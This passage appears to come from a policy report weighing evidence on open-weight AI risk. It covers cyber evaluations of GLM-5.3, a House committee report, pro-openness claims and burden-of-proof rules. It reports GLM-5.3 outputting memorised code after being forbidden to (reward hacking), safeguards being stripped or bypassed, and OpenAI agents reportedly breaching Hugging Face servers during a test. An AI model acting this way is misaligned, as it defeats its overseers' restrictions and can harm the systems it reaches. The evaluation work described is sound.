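However, CAISI gave the model three attempts at each flaw and kept the best result, which raises a score. When Japan's AI Safety Institute allowed only one attempt at each flaw in October, the model scored 8.34. Tests by two governments therefore support Z.ai's ExploitBench score. Nobody has confirmed Z.ai's total of 2,436 flaws in the same way.

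CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary had used its evaluation of DeepSeek to promote American AI. CAISI's praise for a Chinese model's abilities does not fit that message well, which makes the finding a little more credible. Readers of any CAISI assessment should still check where each number comes from, because its report on GLM-5.2 used the developer's own results as well as CAISI's tests.

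Also in September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the FBI issued a joint advisory that the House committees later listed among their research. Agencies write advisories to warn organisations about a threat and tell them how to respond, often based on investigations that outsiders can't see. An advisory can be a good guide to what a hospital's security team should do next, but it is not an experiment. The committees rely instead on Anthropic and CAISI for their main statements about GLM-5.3's abilities.

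### Fifty exploits against 56

Anthropic published its analysis on 29 September. Its researchers, Fasano and colleagues, compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and had given it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

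GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. Those are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference of about 1.5 percentage points. If every attempt were independent of the others, the standard error of that difference would be:

√(0.122 × 0.878 ÷ 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 ÷ 410) ≈ 0.023

The gap between the two models is 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 points in GLM-5.3's favour to about 6 points in Mythos Preview's. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about half the time, so "comparable" is a fair description. The data don't show that the models are equal, because true rates of 10% for GLM-5.3 and 16% for Mythos Preview would also fit.

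The attempts were probably not independent. The number 410 suggests that each model had ten attempts at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, and a model that succeeds with a flaw once is likely to succeed with it again. Repeated attempts on the same flaw therefore add less information than attempts on new flaws would. A standard formula estimates how many independent attempts the data are worth:

410 ÷ (1 + (10 − 1) × *r*)

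Here *r* measures how similar the results are for attempts on the same flaw, from 0 (no more similar than results for different flaws) to 1 (identical). If *r* is 0.5, the 410 attempts provide about as much information as 75 independent ones. The range for GLM-5.3's success rate then widens from 9%–15% to roughly 5%–20%. The comparison between the models may be less affected, because both faced the same flaws and some of the uncertainty cancels out. Calculating how much cancels out would require the results for each flaw.

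Those results would also show a defender how many different flaws the model can exploit, which can't be determined from the total. Fifty successes could mean that GLM-5.3 exploited the same five flaws every time and never exploited the other 36. But if all the flaws were equally hard, a model with a 12.2% success rate would exploit about 30 of the 41 at least once in ten attempts, because 1 − 0.878^10 is about 0.73. The second model would be much more useful to a criminal, who needs an exploit to work only once and can discard the failures.

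Neither version would show how many real attacks to expect. Japan's institute, which used the same benchmark, noted that ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, without the other layers of protection in a real browser. Those layers may stop an exploit that succeeds in the benchmark. The flaws are also old and publicly documented, so descriptions of them may have been in a model's training data, and exploiting them does not show that the model can find new ones. A real attacker would also have to choose a victim, reach the victim's computer and profit from the break-in without getting caught.

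The two companies' models differed more in their safeguards than in their exploit counts. When Fasano and colleagues simulated attacks on GLM-5.3, basic methods defeated its safeguards in 64% to 100% of cases, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Ordinary customers could not get Mythos Preview at all. The case that release added risk is therefore stronger for GLM-5.3 than for Kimi K3, whose testers did not measure how well closed models' safeguards hold up. But simple techniques are a weak test of Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

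Anthropic also stood to gain from the result. It competes with free models, and its decision to restrict Mythos Preview looks wiser if the same ability in a rival's model is dangerous. But a company has little to gain commercially from announcing that a free model roughly matches one it was withholding. Anthropic's researchers also acknowledged that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

### A test that first gave the wrong answer

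Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government technology agency, published its results on 30 October. Four weeks earlier, it had reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based that conclusion on GLM-5.2, although the weights of GLM-5.3 had already been public for about a month.

In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, less than a quarter of its predecessor's score, which seemed to confirm the earlier conclusion. The staff then read the logs and found that the model had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it could not have scored on those tasks even with a perfect exploit. They changed three settings that controlled how the test software handled the model's reasoning and ran both Chinese models again. The table shows the new results. Its last two columns use a five-level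 scale, on which the top level means controlling what the program does next. The first counts the flaws on which a model reached the top level, and the second counts those on which it reached at least the middle level.

| Model | First score | Score after the changes | Top level | Middle level or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 0.61 | 8.34 | 8 of 41 | 31 of 41 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 2.80 | 3.37 | 0 of 41 | 5 of 41 |
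| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 5.22 | Not repeated | 1 of 41 | 19 of 41 |

The same weights scored nearly 14 times as high after the software around them changed. A legislator who had seen only the first run would have had an official figure that made GLM-5.3 look harmless. A similar problem may help explain why all eight open models scored zero in the 2024 hacking test that NTIA cited. The institute wrote that a failure under one set of conditions does not prove that an open-weight model lacks an ability, because attackers can freely change the tools and instructions.

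The comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 is uneven because the institute repeated the test only for the two Chinese models, and Claude might also have gained from better settings. But GLM-5.2 gained only about half a point, so Claude would have needed an unusually large improvement to catch up with GLM-5.3. The institute could not tell which of its three changes had mattered, because it had made them all at once.

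Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks would have cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per task, which is cheap enough for a criminal to try many times. 日本時事新聞 also mentions reports of attackers installing open-weight models on cloud computers they had hijacked, in which case the victim presumably pays for the computing.

The institute has no model to sell, but it did use the results to propose its own method for deciding which software flaws to fix first. It said it had not tested whether the method helps.

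### Irregular's 13 scenarios

The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack. It built 13 simulated scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, complete steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once each. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

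The model succeeded at least once in three of the 13 scenarios, or 23%, but that percentage means little by itself. Irregular designed the scenarios, so they are not a random sample of real attacks, and "at least once" could mean one success in two attempts or one in fifty. The result does show that the model can sometimes complete a long attack on a simulated network, which ExploitBench does not test.

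In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The original programs were probably in the model's training data. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which could reveal the planted flaw when compared with the altered program. This broke no rule of the test, and closed models did it too. It suggests that tests built on public code, including ExploitBench, may partly measure memory, and cutting off the model's internet access would not prevent this.

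Irregular then ran another set of tests in which it explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output memorised code. The model repeatedly output memorised code anyway and used it to reach correct answers. The researchers called this reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by breaking a condition that made the result meaningful.

Nothing in Pogorelec's article suggests that GLM-5.3 cheated its way through the attack scenarios, but a hurried reader might conclude that it did, because the headline makes the rule-breaking look like the main finding. An attacker will hardly mind how a model arrived at a working exploit, but a bank that connects the model to its own systems needs it to follow restrictions. Irregular advised organisations to check this before giving the model more access.

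Irregular works in AI security, so alarming results are good for its business. But its warning about memorised code casts some doubt on its own kind of test, and a company that only wanted to cause alarm would have had little reason to publish that warning.

### Firefox and Chrome

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on current software instead of a benchmark. Mozilla publishes security fixes in the Firefox browser's code before the update reaches users, so anyone who understands a fix has a short time to attack people who don't have it yet. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, working by itself, turned such fixes into exploits for six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 worth of computing. An attacker could have used the exploits to read files and steal passwords from anyone who opened the attacker's web page.

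A Russian news item, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), adds several details. The six releases were all those between 17 September and 26 October, so Epoch AI did not pick the easy ones. The model took 12 to 48 hours each time. Each attack also depended on an unpublished flaw that the model rediscovered, so the published fixes alone were not enough. Mozilla closed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it.

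The same method failed against Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying. GLM-5.3 had scored well on ExploitBench, which tests only flaws in Chrome's V8 component, so this failure is good evidence that the benchmark overstates what the model can do to a fully protected browser. An honest summary for a committee needs both the $1,000 result and the $100,000 failure, because either one could be cited alone to alarm or reassure its members. Epoch AI warned that a better model might succeed against Chrome.

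Epoch AI is a non-profit research group and doesn't sell a competing model. Its experiment comes closer than any other test of GLM-5.3 to measuring a real danger, because the targets were programs that millions of people were using. But the experiment had no victims, and it doesn't show how much more an attacker could do with GLM-5.3 than with a closed model or a skilled colleague.

### Lambert's two posts

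By October people could also ask whether anything bad had happened. On the 6th, Nathan Lambert, who favours open models, argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that had made Mythos Preview so frightening, yet after more than a month with its weights public there was "little public evidence that much has changed". If Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing trend. In his view, people who warned about open weights had made a falsifiable prediction that was on course to fail.

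Treating the warnings as a prediction was useful, because forecasts in this dispute often include no test that could refute them. But a month is a short time, because companies can take months to notice a break-in. Investigators may also never learn which model helped if the criminal ran it privately. Blanco wrote, more carefully than some of Lambert's readers might, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3.

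Later in October, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October after what he called a steady barrage of feedback, some of it reasonable. Some critics had told him that the AI safety community never predicted a true disaster. He looked for examples and found that the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster", and that Anthropic had written that the fallout from such abilities spreading "could be severe".

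Both sides have a point, because Wiblin's statement is much stronger than Anthropic's. Wiblin's will look wrong if criminals use GLM-5.3 for a few years without a disaster. Almost no outcome would disprove Anthropic's, because it is only about what "could" happen. However, Anthropic was right that such abilities would soon spread, since GLM-5.3 appeared about four months later.

Lambert said he largely stood by the earlier post but was "nervous about it", and noted that he is not a security expert. He conceded that "fine" was the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the software industry works, and that he should have given more credit to those who had described the risk reasonably. But he still argued that finding an exploit is only one step towards harm. In the Firefox case, for example, an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

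Black October is weaker evidence against his first post than it may seem. People usually disclose flaws so that somebody can fix them, and a disclosure doesn't mean that an attack occurred. Defenders were also using AI to search for flaws, including closed models, so we can't tell from the number of disclosures what GLM-5.3 contributed. Black October did strain security teams, though, and a measure of harm that counted only successful attacks would miss that.

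### The sentences in the House report

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party had been investigating since April. They requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, maker of the coding tool Cursor. They also spoke to security executives and leading AI developers, some of which presumably compete with Z.ai. The chairmen also had a policy to promote. They open their foreword by comparing Chinese AI models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later spent billions of dollars replacing.

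The table sets five statements from the foreword beside the evidence for them.

| What the committees wrote | Source or nearest evidence | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu's model builds complete exploits at a level "comparable to Mythos Preview" | Anthropic: 50 successes against 56 in 410 attempts each | Fair for the benchmark |
| It is the most cyber-capable open-weight model "released to date" | CAISI, 17 September | Correct in September; newer models need testing |
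| People can strip its safeguards for "a few thousand dollars in compute" | No source beside the price; many earlier tests on other models | Right about the safeguards; the price is uncertain |
| Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity | Depends on the test | True for building exploits; doubtful for cyber skills in general |
| South Korea's bank breaches are "an early warning" | Public reports about a tool running on a DeepSeek model | Evidence of real harm, but not about GLM-5.3's abilities |

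The committees are careful to attribute the first statement to a developer rather than present it as their own finding. But they identify the developer only as "an American frontier AI developer". Readers who don't recognise this as Anthropic can't tell that the developer was comparing a rival's model with its own, or that it had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous to release. The sentence also omits that both models failed in more than 85% of their attempts.

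The second statement may have been out of date by the time the committees published it. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, seven weeks after CAISI's assessment and 16 days before the House report. GLM-5.3 may still have been better at hacking, but a September assessment couldn't establish that.

The price in the third statement may well be too high. In 2024, researchers removed the refusals of a 70-billion-weight Llama model for less than $2.50. GLM-5.3 is more than four times as large, but that doesn't obviously raise the cost to thousands of dollars. The figure matters little anyway, because many attackers wouldn't need to pay to remove the safeguards. Irregular met no refusals, and Anthropic got past the safeguards with simple techniques.

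The fourth statement is the hardest to judge. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai released the weights of a comparable model, GLM-5.3, in late August, less than five months later. That supports the committees on building exploits. But Barry, using Epoch AI's broader index of cyber skills, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Irregular's results suggest an even longer lag, since it had first seen similar progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. The assumption of a safe six months was already doubtful in July, when UK AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months. The committees could have defended a statement that the lag varies from less than five months to about eight, depending on the skill.

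The South Korean case is the only part of the chain that involves real victims. The committees write that over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

The breaches are a serious problem for anyone who says that open models have done no harm, and they had already begun when Lambert published his first post. But the case appears directly after the paragraph on GLM-5.3, and a reader could easily take it as proof of what that model can do. The attack involved a DeepSeek model, but that doesn't show that it depended on the model. Investigators would have to work out what the model and the tool around it each contributed, and whether the attacker could have done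 the same with a closed model or with the ordinary programs that security testers have used for years. If the model turned out to be essential, the breaches would be stronger evidence of marginal risk than any benchmark score.

Some of the committees' evidence is not public. They received classified briefings, and their report's table of contents lists a classified annex after two public ones on Zhipu's links to the Chinese military's cyberspace force and on state support for Chinese AI developers. Outsiders can't tell whether the classified annex contains further tests of GLM-5.3, intelligence about attacks or something unrelated to either. They can check everything in the first four rows of the table without it. If a witness cites the House report for a stronger claim, such as a confirmed attack with GLM-5.3, a legislator with clearance can look for the claim in the annex and ask the committees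 to state publicly whether it rests on a test, an investigation or an analyst's judgement.

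## Testing the claims made in favour of open release

The House committees wanted Congress to worry about open weights. Companies and campaigners that favour open release also make technical claims, and some of these have reached governments without any evidence. One came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and campaigns against strict AI rules.

### Andreessen Horowitz and the black box

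Anyone with a model's weights can read every number in the file, but reading them doesn't explain why the model gives a particular answer. People therefore call such models black boxes, and researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out what happens inside them. This matters to regulators because a developer who can't explain a model's behaviour can't promise much about what it will do in a new situation.

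In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, and President Biden in an open letter, that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. The firm said this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models", as quoted in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* (If Anyone Builds It). Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI also signed the letter, according to the Press Herald. In December Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, wrote to a Senate forum that the industry had "now solved this problem" (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*, 2023).

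Casado gave no source and didn't say what the advances were. The same statement says that people who warn of disaster offer "minimal or no data". The firm may have been referring to work from that October, in which Anthropic's researchers found readable patterns inside a language model with one layer, whereas commercial models have dozens.

Even if the claim about interpretability were true, it wouldn't justify open release. Knowing exactly why a model refuses a request doesn't stop someone with the weights from training the refusal away. Closed developers would also benefit from better interpretability, so it isn't a reason to prefer open models.

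Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely quotes him calling it "massively against the scientific consensus". Later statements from the field support this. Tech Policy Press quotes a 2025 essay in which Amodei wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and Nanda still called models "mysterious black boxes" in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

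Casado later admitted the claim was wrong, according to If Anyone Builds It and Lovely. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to Biden, said that he "hadn't proofread" it and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect". But If Anyone Builds It says there was no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. Lovely adds that Casado still had the claim pinned to his Twitter page months after the admission.

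Both sources are hostile to the firm. *If Anyone Builds It* is the website of a campaigning book about the dangers of superhuman AI, and Lovely calls the claim a lie. Calling it a lie implies that the firm knew it was false, but Carmack's explanation suggests that some signatories were merely careless. The firm and Casado did not respond to Lovely's request for comment.

Lovely also traced the firm's claim that SB 1047's shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. Fei-Fei Li made a similar claim in *Fortune* without mentioning that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her company. Nancy Pelosi then cited Li and a letter from other members of Congress when she opposed the bill, and OpenAI cited Pelosi and those members in its own letter. An aide who counted Li, Pelosi and OpenAI as three independent critics would have counted some of the same arguments more than once.

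### What the Lords committee concluded

Andreessen Horowitz's claim doesn't seem to have persuaded anyone on the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which heard 41 expert witnesses and received more than 900 pages of written evidence. The committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024) described language models as "very complex and poorly understood". It warned that a failure in a system controlling water or electricity could be extremely hard to fix because of the models' "black-box nature". The report did quote the firm on policy, citing its fear that large AI companies would use "speculative claims of AI risk" to shut out competitors.

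Peers were less careful with a weak claim from the other side. They cited a preprint by "Kevin Esvelt et al" as evidence that models could already help with pandemic pathogens. The preprint reported the hour-long classroom exercise at MIT. Peers did add that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities.

The committee found "a credible security risk" from the uncontrollable spread of highly capable open models, but judged that a complete ban would be "disproportionate and likely ineffective". It asked the body that is now UK AISI to find ways of tracking models after release and to review how far it is safe to publish some models' weights, code and training data. It also wanted ministers to make competition an explicit aim and to avoid stifling low-risk open models, without favouring open developers over closed ones.

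The minister, Viscount Camrose, told peers that if open models could be frozen in their current state, the government "would be very much in favour of it", but he was worried about the next generation of models. The committee's chair, Tina Stowell, later urged the government to avoid policies that limit open-source AI (Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*).

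### How far open models resemble open-source software

Casado also told senators that open-source software is safe because "thousands, if not millions, of eyes" search every line for flaws. *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), from a coalition that included the Center for Democracy & Technology, cited the success of open-source software too.

The July 2026 industry letter, whose signatories include Andreessen Horowitz and Microsoft, makes the argument more cautiously. It appeared while the Trump administration was weighing action against open models after the debut of Kimi K3, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The signatories point out that open-source software supports most of the internet and many systems used by the US military. They say this software proved that transparency "can be more secure than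 obscurity", and they argue that AI safety "may depend" on letting more people test models.

Open weights make it easier for outsiders to test a model. Within months of Llama 2's release, academics showed that fine-tuning removes its refusals. Japan's AI Safety Institute could change its test software and run GLM-5.3 again without asking Z.ai. Outsiders can also examine an open model's internal workings as it runs, which they can't do through a closed developer's website.

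But looking inside a model is much harder than reading a program. If Anyone Builds It describes how researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, investigated why Llama 3.1 8B gave 9.11 as the bigger number when asked to compare it with 9.9. They had recorded what kinds of text activated each part of the model. The question activated parts associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the parts for dates and verses, the model answered correctly.

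This research was impressive, and it needed open weights. But according to the website, a programmer could have fixed the same mistake in a five-line program without such ingenuity. Millions of people could read a file of weights without spotting the error, because no line of the file contains it.

Language models are also harder to repair. At a House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee hearing on 8 November 2023, John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems, said that engineers design aviation software so that they can find and fix faults quickly. He didn't think anyone could yet analyse language models in that way. For comparison, the committee noted that engineers took 45 minutes to find the bug behind Britain's 2014 air traffic control failure.

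Nobody can recall old copies of open-source software or of open models. A hospital running a flawed program is the likely victim of the flaw, so it has every reason to install the update, but a fraudster using an old model to write scam messages has no reason to replace it with a safer one. The software analogy therefore fits flaws that endanger a model's own user, such as the ease with which hijackers took over agents running on DeepSeek's R1, better than it fits misuse.

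Most models described as "open" also disclose less than open-source software does. Open-source developers publish the code people wrote, while a file of weights is closer to a finished program than to source code. The Lords committee avoided the term "open source" because its meaning was contested, and the Abundance Institute (2024) told NTIA that the categories the agency was trying to separate were "amorphous concepts".

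Public code also doesn't guarantee that somebody will find the flaws. In 2014 researchers found a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that encrypted much of the web's traffic, after it had been in the public code for two years. Openness can also help attackers, as when GLM-5.3 turned Mozilla's published fixes into working exploits for Firefox. Open-source software is still a good argument for letting outsiders test models, but it can't show that releasing a particular model's weights makes the public safer.

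### When no evidence of risk means something

GitHub, Databricks and several other commenters told NTIA in 2024 that the available evidence did not show any added risk from open models. Both companies had a stake in the answer because GitHub hosts open-source projects and Databricks released its own open-weight model, DBRX, on 27 March, the day comments closed.

Advocates of open release had a respectable case. Most of the misuse studies that Kapoor and colleagues checked had not shown marginal risk, the RAND and OpenAI trials had found no statistically significant uplift, and Llama 2 had been public for eight months without a known catastrophe.

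How much such a failure to find risk should reassure anyone depends on how likely the search was to find it. Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that a model doubles people's success at a dangerous task and that it has no effect. A trial then reports no significant difference. If *p* is the trial's chance of detecting a doubling, and the risk of a false alarm is 5%, the legislator should now believe in the doubling with probability:

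(1 − *p*) ÷ ((1 − *p*) + 0.95)

The table applies this to the trial sizes and results discussed earlier. The figure for the 2026 laboratory trial refers to a doubling of the odds of success, which is nearly the same as a doubling of the success rate when few people succeed.

| Evidence | Chance of detecting a doubling | Belief in the doubling afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | None | 50% |
| A trial with 25 people per group | About 17% | 47% |
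| The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues | 36% | 40% |
| A trial with about 200 people per group | 80% | 17% |

A small trial that finds no added risk gives a legislator little reason to change their mind, while a large trial with the same result is real evidence that the added risk is absent. Both would appear in a speech as "no evidence of added risk".

The first row fits open release best, because neither RAND nor OpenAI had compared open models with closed ones. The commenters could accurately say that nobody had demonstrated an added risk of biological attack, but not that anyone had tested for one and ruled it out. NTIA did not make this distinction when it wrote, without a supporting source, that no current model offered uplift.

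A blanket claim of no added risk was also wrong about sexual images, where Kapoor and colleagues, who included a GitHub employee, had found considerable marginal risk. In its request for comments, NTIA had said that poor monitoring of open models might worsen harms such as the creation of intimate images without consent. The operator of a closed service has at least a chance to notice when people use it to make child sexual abuse images. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee quoted the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats such images, as saying that people could download legal software and make them offline "with no opportunity for detection".

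By late 2026 the claim was out of date for hacking as well. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that its release gave attackers some additional help, though the tests didn't measure any harm. Nathan Lambert had argued in October that little had changed, but by the end of the month he was "nervous" about that judgement. For biological weapons, there is still "no evidence" mostly because nobody has run the relevant trial.

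### Help for defenders

An incident in July 2026 gave the signatories of the industry letter a good example of how open models can help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers over a weekend and stolen credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

The responders had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. They first tried to analyse it with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. So they ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. They say the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no stolen credentials or attack data left the company.

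Open models provided a real benefit in this emergency because the responders didn't need a provider's permission and could keep the data on their own systems. But this was one incident, the estimate of time saved is the company's own, and nobody else analysed the same log by another method for comparison. Hugging Face's business also depends on open models.

Fortune (2026) wrote that the team had tried an unnamed model from one leading US company, but Hugging Face referred to models and providers in the plural. Hugging Face also said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and anyone who cites the case in support of open release should include that caveat.

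At the time, Hugging Face didn't know what model the attacker had used, and suggested either a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. In August the evaluation group METR reported that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, which had broken in during a cybersecurity test. So a closed developer's system carried out the attack, and a Chinese open model helped investigate it. This counts against treating closed models as the safe choice, but it is little evidence of whether attackers or defenders gain more when both can download the same weights.

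Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows how open release can help both defenders and attackers. An outside group with no special access made a widely used browser safer by reporting a flaw that GLM-5.3 had rediscovered, but a criminal could have run the same model and kept the flaw secret.

Selected defenders used Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of flaws, which shows that defenders can also benefit from a capable model without it being released to everyone. However, somebody has to choose those defenders, and a small hospital or a company attacked at the weekend may not have access.

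Dario Amodei made a broader objection in his reply to the industry letter. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control, but he did not accept that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers" (Anthropic (2026)). He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. He argued that in biology, a capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

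Amodei offered no measurement for this either, and his company sells closed models. His example is still a fair challenge to the letter, which generalises from cybersecurity, because vaccinating a country takes much longer than releasing a software fix, which a company can do overnight.

A trial could measure part of the benefit of open weights to defenders by giving security teams the log of a simulated attack and randomly assigning them an open model, a closed model with its normal safeguards, or a closed model with special access for defenders. The comparison would show how much time open weights save and whether special access would save as much. The trial would have to include small organisations, because a company like Hugging Face already has the staff and computers to run a large model.

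### Help for safety research

Researchers have a simpler case, because many of their experiments are impossible without weights. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman told a Senate forum that growing secrecy endangered American leadership in both innovation and AI safety. Her non-profit, EleutherAI, trains and publishes open models. The civil society coalition made a similar point in its letter to NTIA, which, according to CDT, warned that restrictions could leave critical safety problems "under-addressed".

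The best figure for what researchers lose with closed models concerns Codex, a coding model that OpenAI launched in August 2021. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) reports that nearly a hundred papers had used Codex, and that many became impossible to reproduce once OpenAI withdrew access. The figure counts papers at risk rather than failed attempts to reproduce them, and it comes from an index that promotes open AI. Still, only OpenAI had Codex, so researchers could not get it elsewhere.

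Openness has produced safeguards as well as attacks. The experiment with filtered training data in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, required full control of the weights. Nearly all the early evidence about fine-tuning came from open models or from a service that OpenAI chose to sell. This also supports openness, even when the results weakened the case for it.

The marginal test should apply to these benefits just as it does to risks. Releasing a new model helps research only if scientists can learn something from it that they couldn't learn from older open models or through supervised access to a closed one. Transluce and *Deep Ignorance* both used models far smaller than the ones that worry legislators. But some findings do require larger models. FAR.AI found more dangerous capability in larger models once the safeguards were removed, which nobody would discover by studying only small ones.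 A witness who says that a release will help safety research should be able to name a question that researchers couldn't answer without it.

Anthropic wants testing before release to determine whether open models pose an increased risk and whether broad access favours attackers or defenders. Such tests can measure what a model can do, but not how many hospitals will use it to find flaws in their own systems or how many researchers will use it to build better safeguards, because those benefits appear only after people have the weights.

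## Deciding how much evidence a policy needs

Legislators have to decide before most of these measurements exist, so any policy needs a burden of proof, which is a rule about who wins when the evidence is inconclusive. If the government bears it, developers may release a model unless officials show that it is dangerous. If developers bear it, they must first show that the model is safe enough, as drug companies must before selling a new medicine in the United States.

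### Evidence rules for federal agencies

US agencies already have rules about evidence. In 2000 Congress added a short provision, now known as the Information Quality Act, to a spending law. It directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to write guidelines on the quality of the information agencies publish. The Act also lets people affected by an error ask the agency to correct it, but they can do little if the agency refuses. In 2006 a federal appeals court dismissed a case about government advice on salt, holding that the Act gives nobody a legal right to have information corrected.

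The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) added a peer review requirement in December 2004. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Peer Review*, OMB's first proposal covered any scientific or technical study that regulators might use. The final version, OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005), requires qualified specialists to review only "influential" scientific information before an agency publishes it. Information is influential if it has a clear and substantial effect on important policies or business decisions. Agencies can mostly choose the kind of review. For the most influential assessments, they must also publish the reviewers' names, the reviewers' reports and their own response.

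Most of the evidence about open weights falls outside these rules, as the table shows.

| Document | Does the peer review bulletin apply? |
|---|---|
| Amodei's 2023 testimony, or the House report on GLM-5.3 | No. It binds executive agencies, not Congress or its witnesses |
| A preprint such as *BadLlama* | Not by itself, but it can apply if an agency adopts the finding as its own |
| NTIA's 2024 report | Possibly, if its factual claims count as influential scientific information |
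| NIST's press announcement about DeepSeek | No. OMB excluded press releases, though the evaluation behind one may be covered |
| A classified test that only officials see | No. The agency isn't publishing anything |

NTIA's report is the hardest case. OMB gave the example of an agency that relies on an outside study to declare that some behaviour causes a disease. NTIA similarly declared that no current model offers uplift, and a reviewer who checked the footnote would probably have objected. NTIA had invited public comments, but OMB warned that these are no substitute for peer review, because the people who know most about a subject may not write in.

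NTIA only gave advice, which is much harder to challenge in court than a regulation. Companies can sue over a new regulation, and judges can strike it down if the agency ignored important evidence. In 2002, a federal appeals court threw out the tobacco industry's case against a government report on second-hand smoke because the report had no direct legal effect. An advisory report can still shape policy for years because people go on quoting it.

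### "Gold Standard Science"

In May 2025, President Trump issued another set of evidence rules, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. It lists nine qualities agencies should look for, including reproducibility, unbiased peer review and the absence of conflicts of interest. Tran and colleagues point out that he had withdrawn a Biden memorandum that also told agencies to base decisions on the best available science, so both administrations officially agree on that principle.

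Hardly any study in the dispute over open weights has all nine. Anthropic tested a rival's model, OpenAI tested its own, and many of the most useful experiments are preprints. Officials don't have to discard studies that lack some of the nine. The order directs them to weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance, considering its design and whether others can repeat it, as well as whether it was peer reviewed. An official could therefore give a preprint with a good control group more weight than a reviewed paper without one. This approach is sensible for legislators too.

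The order also discourages agencies from relying on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios unless the law requires it or the scenario is "otherwise pertinent". An official could cite this rule to dismiss a forecast of AI-assisted attacks, or cite the "otherwise pertinent" exception to use it. Large biological attacks are so rare that almost any scenario involving one is unlikely, but an unlikely disaster can still justify a cheap precaution.

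Another provision requires officials' statements to match the results of the analysis and convey its uncertainty. It was already in force in September 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek to warn against foreign AI in general. His statement is hard to reconcile with that provision.

But in national security work, the head of each agency decides how far the agency has to follow the order, and Lutnick heads the Commerce Department. If the evaluation counts as national security work, he could decide whether the rule applied to his own statement. An official he designated would handle any complaint, and the order gives outsiders no right to sue.

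Soon after Trump signed the order, the Federation of Associations in Behavioral & Brain Sciences objected in *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025) that a political appointee decides which findings need "correcting" and that nothing in the order prevents political interference before scientists publish. The DeepSeek case suggests that an appointee can also leave an exaggeration uncorrected.

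### Europe's trigger

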